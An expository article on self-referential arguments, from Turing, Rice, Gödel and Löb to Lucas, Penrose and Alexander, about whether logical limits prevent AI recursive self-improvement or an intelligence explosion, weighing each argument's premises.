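# Self-referential arguments about limits of intelligence and how to assess them

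## What the arguments claim and the logic they use

Self-referential arguments about the limits of intelligence are arguments that features of an intelligence's own reasoning prevent it from improving itself, or building a better successor, beyond some point. A "successor" is either the system that results when an AI rewrites itself or a separate AI that it builds. In these arguments the obstacle is self-reference, which occurs when a statement, program or mind takes itself, or a description of itself, as its subject. Depending on the version, a mind cannot fully model itself, prove its own reasoning sound, recognise every improvement, or produce more than it already contains. Shortages of chips, energy or data play no part in these arguments.

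*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an AI system is a program whose only task is to output 1 on the input 0. The current version fails and outputs 0. A gate, which is an automatic procedure that must halt and either accept or reject a proposed change to an AI, has to decide whether a new version is better. The new version in the example is "good if rejected and bad if accepted". It contains a copy of the gate and, on the input 0, uses that copy to evaluate itself. If the gate accepts, the new version outputs 0 and is no better than the current one. If the gate rejects, the new version outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

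Every gate that always reaches a verdict has a candidate of this kind that defeats it, but no single candidate defeats all gates. A second gate may correctly judge the program that the first misjudged. Moser and colleagues rule out a single gate that is right about every possible candidate, but they do not conclude that self-improvement is impossible.

The arguments are aimed at an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

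The process that would drive the explosion is now called recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements, directly or by building successors. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, collected a long list of reasons why it might stop, some theorems and some analogies. More recently, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, asked whether there is an absolute barrier to the process and, if so, what its formal nature is. Such a barrier would be a ceiling, a level of some measured quantity that a system or chain of systems cannot pass. People cite only a few theorems for a ceiling, and these are closely related.

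### The halting problem

Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can number all programs. A program's number represents its source code, and a program can take another program's number, or its own, as input.

Some programs finish and some run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing asked, in effect, whether one program could tell which. Call the hoped-for program H. It takes a program number i and an input n, it always halts, and it outputs 1 if program i halts on n and 0 if program i runs forever on n. The proof that H cannot exist, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* entry uses, goes like this:

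1. Suppose H exists.
2. Use H to build another program, G. On an input x, G first runs H on the pair (x, x). The output shows whether program x halts on its own number.
3. If H outputs 0, G halts. If H outputs 1, G goes into an endless loop.
4. G is a program, so it has a number. Call it g.
5. Run G on g, and suppose it halts. By line 3, H must have output 0 on (g, g), which means that program g runs forever on g. But program g is G, and it halted. Contradiction.
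6. Suppose instead that G runs forever on g. Then H must have output 1 on (g, g), which means that program g halts on g. It does not. Contradiction.
7. G either halts on g or it does not, and both cases are impossible. So H does not exist.

Mathematicians call this kind of proof diagonalization. It can be pictured as a table with a row for every program, a column for every input, and "halts" or "loops" in each cell. On each input x, G does the opposite of what program x does on input x, which is the entry on the table's diagonal. G therefore differs from every row in at least one cell. Since the table has a row for every program, G cannot be a program. The only doubtful part of its construction was H, so H cannot be a program either. In general, diagonalization builds an object, such as the candidate that fooled the gate, that differs from or defeats every item on a list or every output of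 a given procedure.

Turing's theorem rules out a procedure that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will ever halt. Narrower questions can still be answered. If a program halts, running it long enough will confirm this, but there is no general way to confirm that a program will never halt. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it halts within that limit, and for many programs it is obvious whether they ever halt.

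### Kleene's recursion theorem

The candidate in the opening example ran the gate on itself, so it needed its own source code as data. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can use its own source code this way, even though nobody can copy a program into itself before the program is complete.

Kleene's recursion theorem concerns computable procedures that edit programs. If f is a computable procedure that accepts the number of any program and always returns the number of a program, then some program n computes exactly the same function as its edited version, program f(n). Such an n is called a fixed point of f because the edit leaves its behaviour unchanged, though it may change its text. An equivalent form, more useful in practice, is that for any computable recipe R with two inputs there is a program n that, on input y, carries out R on the pair (n, y). This means a programmer may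 always include the instruction "now take this program's own source code". The simplest use is a program that prints its own text.

To prove this, for each number x, let b(x) be the number of a program that, given input y, runs program x on input x and, if that outputs a number, runs the program with that number on y. Computing b(x) from x only requires editing program text, so it always succeeds. Now let k be the number of a program that computes f(b(x)) from x, and let n = b(k). Given input y, program n first runs program k on input k, which outputs f(b(k)), or f(n). It then runs program f(n) on y. Programs n and f(n) therefore behave the same on every input.

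In the gate example, f takes a program e and returns the program "run the gate on the old version and e; output 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects". The theorem guarantees that some candidate q behaves like f(q), so q reverses the gate's verdict on q.

The construction that leads to a contradiction in Turing's argument yields a working program in Kleene's, so Kleene's theorem does not itself set a limit. For this reason, the logician Robert Soare called its proof "a diagonal argument that fails". The theorem can therefore be used to argue both for and against limits. Moser and colleagues use it to defeat gates, while Zhang and colleagues use it to construct a program that simulates its own source code, as a model of how a machine could inspect and improve itself.

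### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to nearly every question about what a program does. He proved that no procedure that always halts can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if that property meets two conditions. First, the property must depend only on the function the program computes, so two programs with the same outputs on the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. Second, the property must be non-trivial, meaning that at least one program has it and at least one does not.

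Rice's proof turns any such test into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a test exists for some property, and that programs which never output anything lack it. (If they have it, the same argument works with the opposite property.) Let A be a program that has the property. To learn whether program x halts on its own number, we can write a new program that first runs x on x, discards the result and then does whatever A does. If x halts, the new program computes what A computes and has the property. If x runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and lacks it. Applying the test to the new program would therefore settle whether x halts on x, for any x, and Turing's argument shows that no program can do this.

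If the old version of an AI is fixed and the score depends only on behaviour, "better than the old version" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues accordingly describe their basic result about gates as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof also gives a concrete candidate on which a given gate fails.

Rice's theorem shows that no single test can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of its behavior. A proof may still settle the matter for a particular program or for a whole restricted class. Yampolskiy describes the theorem as the impossibility of testing an arbitrarily chosen program for a non-trivial property such as being very intelligent, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that nobody can ever establish such a property of any program. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

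### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Kurt Gödel's two theorems, published in 1931, are about formal theories, whereas Turing, Kleene and Rice dealt with programs. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a machine can check whether a sequence of sentences is a proof. The theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, complete if it proves one or the other for every sentence of its language, and sound if everything it proves is true.

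The first theorem, as improved by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, is that any consistent formal theory F containing a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that there is an arithmetical sentence in the language of F that F neither proves nor refutes.

Gödel's construction has the same structure as the halting proof. He numbered sentences and proofs, as one can number programs, so that a formula of arithmetic, Prov(x), could express "F proves the sentence with number x". The diagonal lemma, the counterpart of Kleene's theorem in logic, is that for any property the language can express, there is a sentence D that F proves equivalent to "D has the property". Applying the lemma to the property of not being provable in F gives a sentence G that F proves equivalent to "F does not prove G".

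If F proves G, then F proves that a proof of G exists, because a proof is a finite object that F can check. By the equivalence, F then proves the negation of G, so F is inconsistent. If F is consistent and proves the negation of G, then F proves that a proof of G exists, although no number codes one. Gödel ruled out this second case with an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency, and Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

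People often describe G as a sentence that "says of itself" that it is unprovable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* entry advises caution with that phrase, because the lemma shows that G and the statement that G is unprovable are equivalent in truth value, not in meaning. The entry also corrects a more damaging misreading, that Gödel discovered truths nobody can prove. Unprovability is always relative to a theory. Adding G to F as an axiom produces a theory that trivially proves G but has an unprovable sentence of its own. The arithmetical condition matters too, since the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, as is the elementary theory of the real numbers.

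The second theorem needs slightly more arithmetic in F and a formula Prov that meets some natural requirements called the derivability conditions. Roughly, if F proves a sentence, then F also proves that the sentence is provable; F proves that this is so; and F proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then B is too. Let Con(F) be the sentence "F does not prove 0 = 1", which expresses that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem is that if F is consistent, F does not prove Con(F). In plain language, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

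Other theories can prove Con(F). In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, using a principle of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. A proof of Con(F) inside F would give little reassurance, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency.

### Löb's theorem

Consistency is a weak virtue; a theory can be consistent and still prove falsehoods. Anyone who relies on F wants it to be sound. F has no single sentence for "everything F proves is true", because no formula in its language can define truth for that language. It can only express soundness piecemeal, with one statement for each sentence A:

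Prov(A) → A, or "if F proves A, then A".

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that, under the same conditions as Gödel's second theorem, a theory F proves the statement "if F proves A, then A" only when F already proves A. The converse is trivial. F can therefore prove few statements of this form, even though each looks like something a reasonable theory should be able to prove about itself.

Grigoryan (2026) points out in *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* that Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is a false sentence, such as 0 = 1. Suppose that F proves Con(F), which is the sentence "F does not prove 0 = 1". A conditional with a false first half is true, so F also proves "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so F proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. Hence no consistent theory proves its own consistency.

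Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose F proves "if F proves A, then A" but does not prove A. Then F together with the negation of A is a consistent theory. This theory proves that F does not prove A, which amounts to proving its own consistency. That contradicts Gödel's second theorem, so F must prove A.

*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, a 2008 post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, summarizes the theorem as the claim that a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. This is right if "assert its own soundness" means proving "if A is provable, then A" for every sentence A. By Löb's theorem, a theory that did so would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. Yudkowsky added in passing that being unable to trust a proof system like one's own might be a problem for AIs that modify themselves.

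### Five questions to put to each argument

All of these theorems are proven, but the arguments about intelligence that cite them are open to dispute. Each argument takes several steps to get from a theorem of logic to a forecast about machines, and any of those steps could be wrong.

Assessing an argument includes checking whether its theorem is valid and on what premises, but some arguments have no theorem. Yampolskiy's list, for example, includes the suggestion that intelligence resembles energy, so that producing more of it from within would be like building a perpetual motion machine. An analogy like this needs its own defence. Where there is a theorem, the result may no longer hold if the premises change slightly. The gate fails because the score depends on what the candidate does over unlimited time. If the score instead counts only what a candidate outputs within a fixed number of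 steps, a gate can simulate each candidate for that many steps. Running this gate takes longer than the limit, so a candidate that runs the gate inside itself runs out of time and scores zero. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can then judge every candidate correctly by the time-limited score.

Whether a theorem limits intelligence depends on what quantity it bounds and whether that quantity tracks capability. Gödel's second theorem shows that a theory cannot prove one particular sentence, but a system that fails to prove it could still design a better aircraft engine. Other arguments bound the length of a program's shortest description, or the accuracy of its model of itself. Capability is itself hard to measure. Yampolskiy asks how to rank two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker.

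Many of the proofs assume an idealized agent that has unlimited time and memory and knows every logical consequence of what it knows. No physical machine meets these premises. Gödel's and Löb's theorems also require a consistent formal theory. According to the research note *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, they apply to a learned system such as a language model only so far as it operates as a theorem prover, because such a model is not a formal theory and its "consistency" has no exact definition. Even a program that proves theorems can work in several theories and move to a stronger one when the first is too weak.

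A limit on intelligence just above human level would matter a great deal, but one far above it, or one that also applies to humans, would hardly affect Good's argument. For example, no human has a method that solves the halting problem for all programs either. After reviewing the limits on computation known in 2015, Yampolskiy judged that machines were probably very far from reaching them, and that a process that eventually stopped there would still look like superintelligence to people.

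Rice's and Gödel's theorems don't involve time, so any limit they place on a system's capability doesn't determine how fast the system approaches it. That could take a week or a thousand years. Estimating the speed requires a growth model, which relates each gain in capability to the effort needed for the next. Improvement can also stall where no theorem sets a limit. Yampolskiy describes an optimising compiler that processes its own code and gains perhaps 20% in speed on the first pass, 3% on the second and soon nothing. The figures are illustrative, but programmers know the pattern.

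### The positions

Six positions apply this logic, or something close to it, to minds and machines.

- Gödel's theorem puts human minds beyond machines, because people can see the truth of a sentence that the machine cannot prove. The physicist Roger Penrose defended this view in books of 1989 and 1994.
- A mind can only design lesser minds, because a designer that could produce a more capable mind would already have that mind's abilities.
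- A closed system cannot add to what it contains, so a program working without outside input cannot raise its own stock of information.
- A mind cannot fully model itself, because a complete self-model (an internal representation of the system's own structure or behaviour) would have to contain a model of the self-model, and so on without end.
- A mind cannot trust a smarter successor, because by Löb's theorem it cannot prove that whatever the successor proves is true.
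- No test can recognise every improvement, whether the test is an ordinary gate or a demand for proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial, is an example of the latter.

Two disputes are common to all six. One is whether a system needs proof or self-understanding to improve at all. The other is whether a ceiling, if there is one, affects the speed or height of a takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it).

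## The view that Gödel's theorem puts human minds beyond machines

The oldest of the six positions holds that machines have a limit that human minds exceed. Ernest Nagel and James Newman argued for it in 1956, but the best-known version comes from the Oxford philosopher John Lucas. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), Lucas concluded from Gödel's first theorem that no machine can be a complete model of a mind. If he is right, nobody can build a machine with all human cognitive abilities, even in principle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Good's ultraintelligent machine would then be impossible too.

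### Lucas's argument

1. Take any machine that someone proposes as a model of a human mathematician. It has a finite number of types of operation and a finite number of built-in assumptions.
2. Write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. This gives a formal theory F, whose theorems are exactly the statements that the machine can produce as true.
3. If F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence G that it does not prove. The machine therefore cannot produce G as true.
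4. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, because G is equivalent to the statement that F does not prove G.
5. The human can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the human.

Adding a random element to the machine makes no difference, as long as the machine chooses only among permitted steps, because F covers everything it could produce on any run.

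An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine corresponds to a stronger theory with a Gödel sentence of its own. The engineer could also automate this step, so that the machine adds Gödel sentences indefinitely. Lucas replied that a finite rule must generate these additions, and that the theory including the rule is still incomplete.

Alan Turing had objected in 1950 that a human who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas answered that the human does not need to, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must name a particular machine that does everything a mind does. Lucas claimed he could find a gap in whichever machine they named. He admitted that the gap was "niggling" and even trivial, and that machines might outdo people in nearly everything else, but he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better. So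 even if his argument succeeded, it would not rule out a machine that designs better machines than any human can.

### What the human has to know

In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised an objection to Nagel and Newman's version that also applies to line 4 of Lucas's. Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. As Chalmers points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), F proves this conditional too. The human therefore outdoes the machine only by knowing that F is consistent.

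Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But a theory that captured everything a mathematician can prove might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody has shown that people could tell whether it was consistent by looking at it. Even a short theory can be hard to judge. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, added the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The resulting theory is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true, which nobody knew in 2018. A mind that could judge the consistency of every theory could also recognize every program that never halts. No program can do that, so an argument that starts by crediting humans with this power assumes its conclusion.

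Lucas accepted that a human must know the machine to be consistent. He proposed inferring this from the consistency of the human mind, since a machine that really matches a consistent mind is also consistent. The argument then depends on humans being consistent, and Putnam had suggested that they might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem would not apply to such machines, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence.

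Lucas replied that human contradictions are like malfunctions. He argued that an inconsistent theory proves every statement, whereas people won't assert just anything and withdraw a claim when they find that it contradicts another. He also thought that Gödel's second theorem doesn't stop people from arguing informally that they are consistent.

This is a fair description of how people treat contradictions they notice, but it doesn't show that none remain. Lucas mentioned that naive set theory, which had seemed part of common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. The appeal to self-correction also weakens the case against machines. Putnam (1995), in a review of *Shadows of the mind*, noted that a program simulating mathematicians who change their minds must be able to retract statements, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. Putnam is right, though Lucas had held that the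 theorem also applies to self-correcting machines. A program can list the theorems of any formal theory without retracting any, but the statements a self-correcting program finally settles on may form a set that no program could list that way.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas did. Let K be the set of arithmetical sentences that an idealized human could prove, and assume that they are all true. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the sentences in K. Then K is the set of theorems of some formal theory, which is consistent because its theorems are true. By Gödel's second theorem, this theory does not prove the true sentence that expresses its own consistency. The idealized human therefore could not prove that sentence either, and could not refute it, because it is true and the human proves only truths.

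Either no machine matches the mathematical output of the human mind, or there are questions about whole numbers that no human could ever settle, or both. Gödel called this a "mathematically established fact". He believed that the mind is not a machine and that human reason can settle every mathematical question, but he did not think he had proved either. If the mind were a machine, he said, it would be one "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and it would mistake this inability for boundlessness.

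Koellner confirmed that the disjunction follows from explicit axioms about truth, machine provability and human provability. The axioms assume an idealized human who knows every truth of elementary logic, though most of these truths are too long to write down with all the particles in the observable universe. Even so, results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the axioms are consistent with the mind being a machine, provided it can't know which machine it is. So no argument from these axioms alone can prove Lucas's conclusion, and Koellner could find no further assumption that Lucas or Penrose had relied on.

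In *Satan stultified*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, Lucas (2003) granted that the argument needs philosophical as well as mathematical premises. One of these concerns the meaning of "machine". In 1961 Lucas had allowed that a sufficiently complex artefact, made of "valves and relays", might answer the Gödel question correctly. He would then say that its builders had created a mind, and that it was no longer a machine in the relevant sense. On this reading, the argument does not limit what engineers can build.

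### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose drew a different conclusion from the same theorem, that something in the brain cannot be computed and that physics will have to change to account for it. His book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains two separate arguments for this.

Penrose's better-known argument begins with the claim, which his critics accept, that human mathematicians do not use an algorithm they can know to be sound. Penrose then tried to rule out the possibility that they use a sound algorithm that nobody can know to be sound. He argued that the axioms and rules of such an algorithm would be ones that mathematicians rely on, and that mathematicians would not rely on a rule whose validity they could not see.

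Putnam replied that a program simulating a mathematician's brain might be as long as the New York telephone directory, and that people could write it down and still be unable to tell whether it produced only correct proofs. Chalmers made a similar point about neural networks, which do not break down into axioms and rules that anyone could inspect one by one. Logicians can construct an equivalent formal theory for any such system, but its rules may be as hard to understand as the network.

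In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman called a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that opinion. He listed several technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorems and judged that correcting them would leave the case unchanged. Penrose (1996) accepted the corrections and complained that almost every critic had overlooked his other argument.

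In that argument the reasoner does not have to inspect F. In Penrose's restatement, "I am F" is shorthand for "F captures every method of mathematical proof open to humans", and the reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On the supposition that axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
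4. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and whatever I can derive from that supposition, F′ should be able to prove.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same goes for any other formal theory.

Chalmers thought this version avoided the obvious flaws, but he traced the contradiction to a different premise, the reasoner's certainty that it is sound. A contradiction arises for any reasoner that knows arithmetic, is aware of its own beliefs, can draw simple inferences, and is certain that its beliefs are consistent. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D equivalent to "the reasoner does not believe D". If the reasoner believed D, it would believe both that it believes D and that it does not, so its beliefs would be inconsistent. The reasoner can work this out, and because it is certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it does not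 believe D. But that conclusion is equivalent to D, so the reasoner now believes D and has contradicted itself.

No step in deriving the contradiction assumes that the reasoner is a machine. A mind that ran on undiscovered physics would fall into the same contradiction, so it can't be evidence that the mind is not a machine. Chalmers concluded that people's reasoning may be sound but that they cannot know this with the certainty Penrose needs.

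Penrose replied that the trouble disappears if the reasoner asserts only sentences stating that a particular computation never halts. He imagined an oracle that asserts every true sentence of this type and no false ones. The oracle can privately trust its own output without contradiction, because D is about belief, so the oracle never has to assert it.

The restriction blocks Chalmers's derivation, but Penrose's argument has to reason from "I am F", which is also not a sentence about a computation that never halts. Whether that reasoning is valid depends on the rules for sentences about truth and human provability, and careless rules lead to the liar paradox. According to Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, the argument seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, which makes its premises inconsistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can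 Be Mechanized, II*, tested the argument in DTK, a formal system in which "true" and "humanly provable" may apply to sentences that contain those words. Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, which proves Gödel's disjunction but neither proves nor refutes either half of it.

Some later papers are more favourable to Penrose's argument. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps that Koellner rejected, by reading the formulas as statements of arithmetic, though it still finds the argument partly inconclusive. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version, then constructs a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but only through a feature that the paper calls pathological. *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* gives the most favourable result, which is still weaker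 than Penrose wanted. It concludes that, under certain conditions, what humans can know in mathematics must differ from what any given formal theory proves. But the difference could also favour the machine, which might prove everything that humans can and more. In that case, humans could never settle whether the machine's theory is consistent.

### Bringsjord's argument about building higher minds

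In 2012 the logician Selmer Bringsjord used a gap of this kind to argue against the intelligence explosion. Computing devices fall into classes according to which functions they can compute. Every ordinary computer belongs to the class of Turing machines. A hypothetical "hypercomputer" would belong to a higher class and could, for example, solve the halting problem. Bringsjord argued that machines limited to Turing computation cannot move themselves or their successors into a higher class. If human minds are in a higher class, such machines will never build a mind equal to a human one, let alone a better one.

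The argument depends on the premise that human or superhuman intelligence requires more than Turing computation, which Lucas and Penrose failed to establish. Without that premise, each machine in Good's chain can be faster than the last and use better methods while still computing only what a Turing machine can. The argument also depends on the premise that a Turing machine cannot design a hypercomputer. No Turing machine can compute what a hypercomputer computes, but the blueprint for a device is a finite text, and a Turing machine can print any finite text. If physics allowed hypercomputers, as Penrose's view of the brain suggests, an ordinary computer might design one by luck or by experiment.

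### What a machine's proofs can show

Feferman held that mathematicians find proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and only afterwards check them in a way that a machine could in principle carry out. He thought that machines could not share the understanding behind the discovery. But if a machine proves conjectures that the best human mathematicians have tried and failed to prove, its practical ability is not limited to human level, whether or not it shares that understanding.

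Such proofs do not affect the in-principle claim, because it concerns only the Gödel sentence built from a machine's own description. Famous conjectures are not sentences of that kind. A proof that a computer can check is also a proof in a formal theory, and Lucas never denied that a machine could produce those. His argument would also be no stronger if a machine failed on every open problem.

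## The view that a mind can only design lesser minds

Even if human minds are machines, it could be true that no machine can design one better than itself. The informal argument for this limit is weak. It says that a designer would already need the better mind's abilities, but programmers have written chess programs that easily beat them. This is possible because someone can know every rule a program uses to choose its moves without knowing which moves it will choose.

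The mathematician Samuel Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, replaced this intuition with a theorem and used it to argue against an intelligence explosion. Roughly, if one machine knows another's code and knows that everything the other believes is true, it ranks higher on Alexander's scale of intelligence. The scale uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) gives a less formal version of the proof and answers the question of whether an AI can create a more intelligent AI with "Not without outside help".

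### Ordinals

An ordinal is a position in an ordering. The ordinals begin with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first ordinal after all of these is ω (omega). The ordinals then continue with ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, which is greater than all of those, then ω·3, and eventually ω·ω, or ω². Later ordinals include ω³, ω to the power ω, and towers of such powers. The first ordinal above all these towers is ε₀ (epsilon-nought), and the ordinals continue beyond it. For any set of ordinals, there is a smallest ordinal greater than all of them.

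Every countdown through the ordinals ends after finitely many steps, a property called well-foundedness, although counting up can go on forever. A countdown from ω must first drop to a whole number, because nothing else lies below ω. That number can be a million or anything larger, but the countdown then has at most that many steps left. A countdown from ω·2 could drop to ω plus a million, take a million steps to reach ω, and then drop to any whole number. No limit on the number of steps can therefore be set in advance.

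### Programs that stand for ordinals

Alexander wanted a simple mathematical structure to represent machines that build machines, and defined a set of programs for this purpose. A program belongs to the set exactly when everything it prints belongs to the set. This rule covers every level at once. Requiring only that a program print programs would not be enough, because those programs might not print anything, and requiring it to print program-printing programs would leave the same problem one level down. Several sets obey the rule, and Alexander chose the smallest. Its members are called notations, and each has a rank, the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the programs it prints.

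- `End` stops without printing anything. Since it has no outputs, none of them can break the rule, so it is a notation. Its rank is 0.
- `Print('End')` prints the program above, so its rank is 1.
- `Print('Print('End')')` prints the program of rank 1, so its rank is 2.
- The program below prints `End`, then `Print('End')`, and so on forever. Its outputs have the ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on, so its own rank is ω.

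```
text = "End"
repeat forever:
    print text
    text = "Print('" + text + "')"
```

Kleene's theorem shows that some programs print their own text. The rule alone would allow them, but choosing the smallest set keeps them out, because each would need a rank greater than its own. For the same reason, no program prints all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a notation, so it would have to print itself.

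### The theorem about parents and children

The machines in the theorem are idealized agents. Alexander imagines cutting off a machine's senses and ordering it to spend eternity stating every fact it knows in a certain formal language. The machine counts as knowing whatever it would state. Alexander also assumes that everything the machine states is true.

A machine's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of every program that it recognizes as a notation. If a machine recognizes only the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on as notations, its rank is ω. If it also recognizes the looping program above, its rank is at least ω + 1.

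Suppose that a truthful machine X creates a truthful machine Y, and that X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. The theorem is that X has a higher rank than Y.

1. Order Y to list forever all the programs it knows to be notations. Y is a machine, so some program P prints exactly this list.
2. X knows Y's code, so X can write P. It only needs to paste Y's code into a general program that simulates a machine under this order.
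3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that every program on the list is a notation.
4. A program that prints only notations is a notation. X therefore knows that P is one, and X's rank is greater than P's.
5. P's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the rank of every program on the list. By definition, this is also Y's rank. So X's rank is greater than Y's.

P plays a role similar to that of the Gödel sentence in Lucas's argument. Y cannot know that P is a notation, because Y's rank would then have to be greater than itself, but X can know it because X knows from outside that Y is truthful.

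The proof also covers a machine that rewrites itself, with the old version as the parent and the new version as the child. It still holds if the parent chooses at random among several possible children. If the parent knows that the child will be truthful whichever one it picks, all the candidates are truthful and the parent outranks each of them.

There can be no endless sequence of truthful machines in which each creates the next and knows the next one's code and that it is truthful, because their ranks would decrease forever, which ordinals cannot do. This conclusion does not mention ranks, so Alexander argues that it should trouble even readers who reject ordinals as a measure of intelligence. The name "Knight-Darwin Law" comes from a biological principle with the same structure, that no line of organisms can reproduce forever without an occasional second parent.

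### Reinhardt's theorem

One objection is that a machine can print an exact copy of itself, which must have the same rank. Alexander replies that a machine that knows its own code can do this, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful. If it knew that, it would also know that it was truthful itself, and William Reinhardt proved in the mid-1980s that an idealized machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

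*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander 2011) gives a short proof that resembles Chalmers's derivation of a contradiction from a reasoner's certainty that it is consistent. Suppose a truthful machine knows arithmetic, knows that it is truthful, and knows that program e prints exactly the sentences it knows. For this machine, a sentence D equivalent to "program e never prints D" amounts to "I do not know D". If D were false, the machine would know D, and D would then be true. The machine can work this out, so it knows D. But then program e prints D, which makes D false.

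A machine can know its own code or its own truthfulness without knowing the other. Carlson's result shows that a machine can know that it is truthful if it does not know which machine it is. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed a truthful machine that knows its exact code but does not know that it is truthful. The construction uses Kleene's theorem to find a program number that correctly describes the machine whose axioms contain that number.

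### What the parent has to know

The example of the copy shows that a machine can build a child of equal rank if it does not know that the child is truthful. It can even build one of higher rank. For example, a machine whose mathematical knowledge consists of Peano arithmetic and its consequences can print a short program that lists every theorem of ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZF is sound, this program has a far higher rank than its parent. Alexander's theorem does not apply, because the parent has no proof that ZF is sound.

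The theorem therefore restricts which machines a parent can know to be truthful, but not which it can build. To reach a conclusion about building, Alexander argues that a designer who wants a highly intelligent child would make sure that it believes no mathematical falsehoods, and so would know both the child's code and its truthfulness. He cites Gödel's remark that a creator "necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". Programming gives reason to doubt this, because a programmer can have every line of a program and still not know what it will do. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property.

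The developer of a trained AI system has all its code, including the numbers set by training, and can copy and run it, but does not know that all the system's mathematical beliefs are true. Training adjusts the numbers until the system does well on examples, but this does not prove that the system never asserts a falsehood. A system that answers a million test questions correctly may deserve a lot of confidence, but step 3 of the proof requires X to know that every program on an infinite list is a notation, including programs that nobody has thought of yet. An AI that trains its successor in the same way knows no more about the successor than a human developer would, so the theorem does not apply to that AI either.

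If the child does believe a mathematical falsehood, it is not truthful, so the theorem again does not apply. A false belief may worry the developer, but the child can still be more capable than its parent, just as some human mathematicians are better at mathematics than their teachers despite making mistakes.

A designer could satisfy the premise by giving the child only axioms that the designer already accepts, together with rules of inference known to preserve truth. The child's lower rank is then unsurprising, because the designer knows the child is truthful only by already accepting everything the child's knowledge rests on.

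### What the rank measures

Alexander does not present the rank as the only correct measure of intelligence, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. The argument for using the rank is that naming larger and larger ordinals takes pattern recognition, creativity and the ability to generalize. After writing programs for ω + 1, ω + 2 and ω + 3, one has to notice the pattern and write a single program that runs through all of them, which gives ω·2. The same kind of generalization leads to ω² and later to ε₀. Alexander compares this process to a ladder that no machine can climb all the way.

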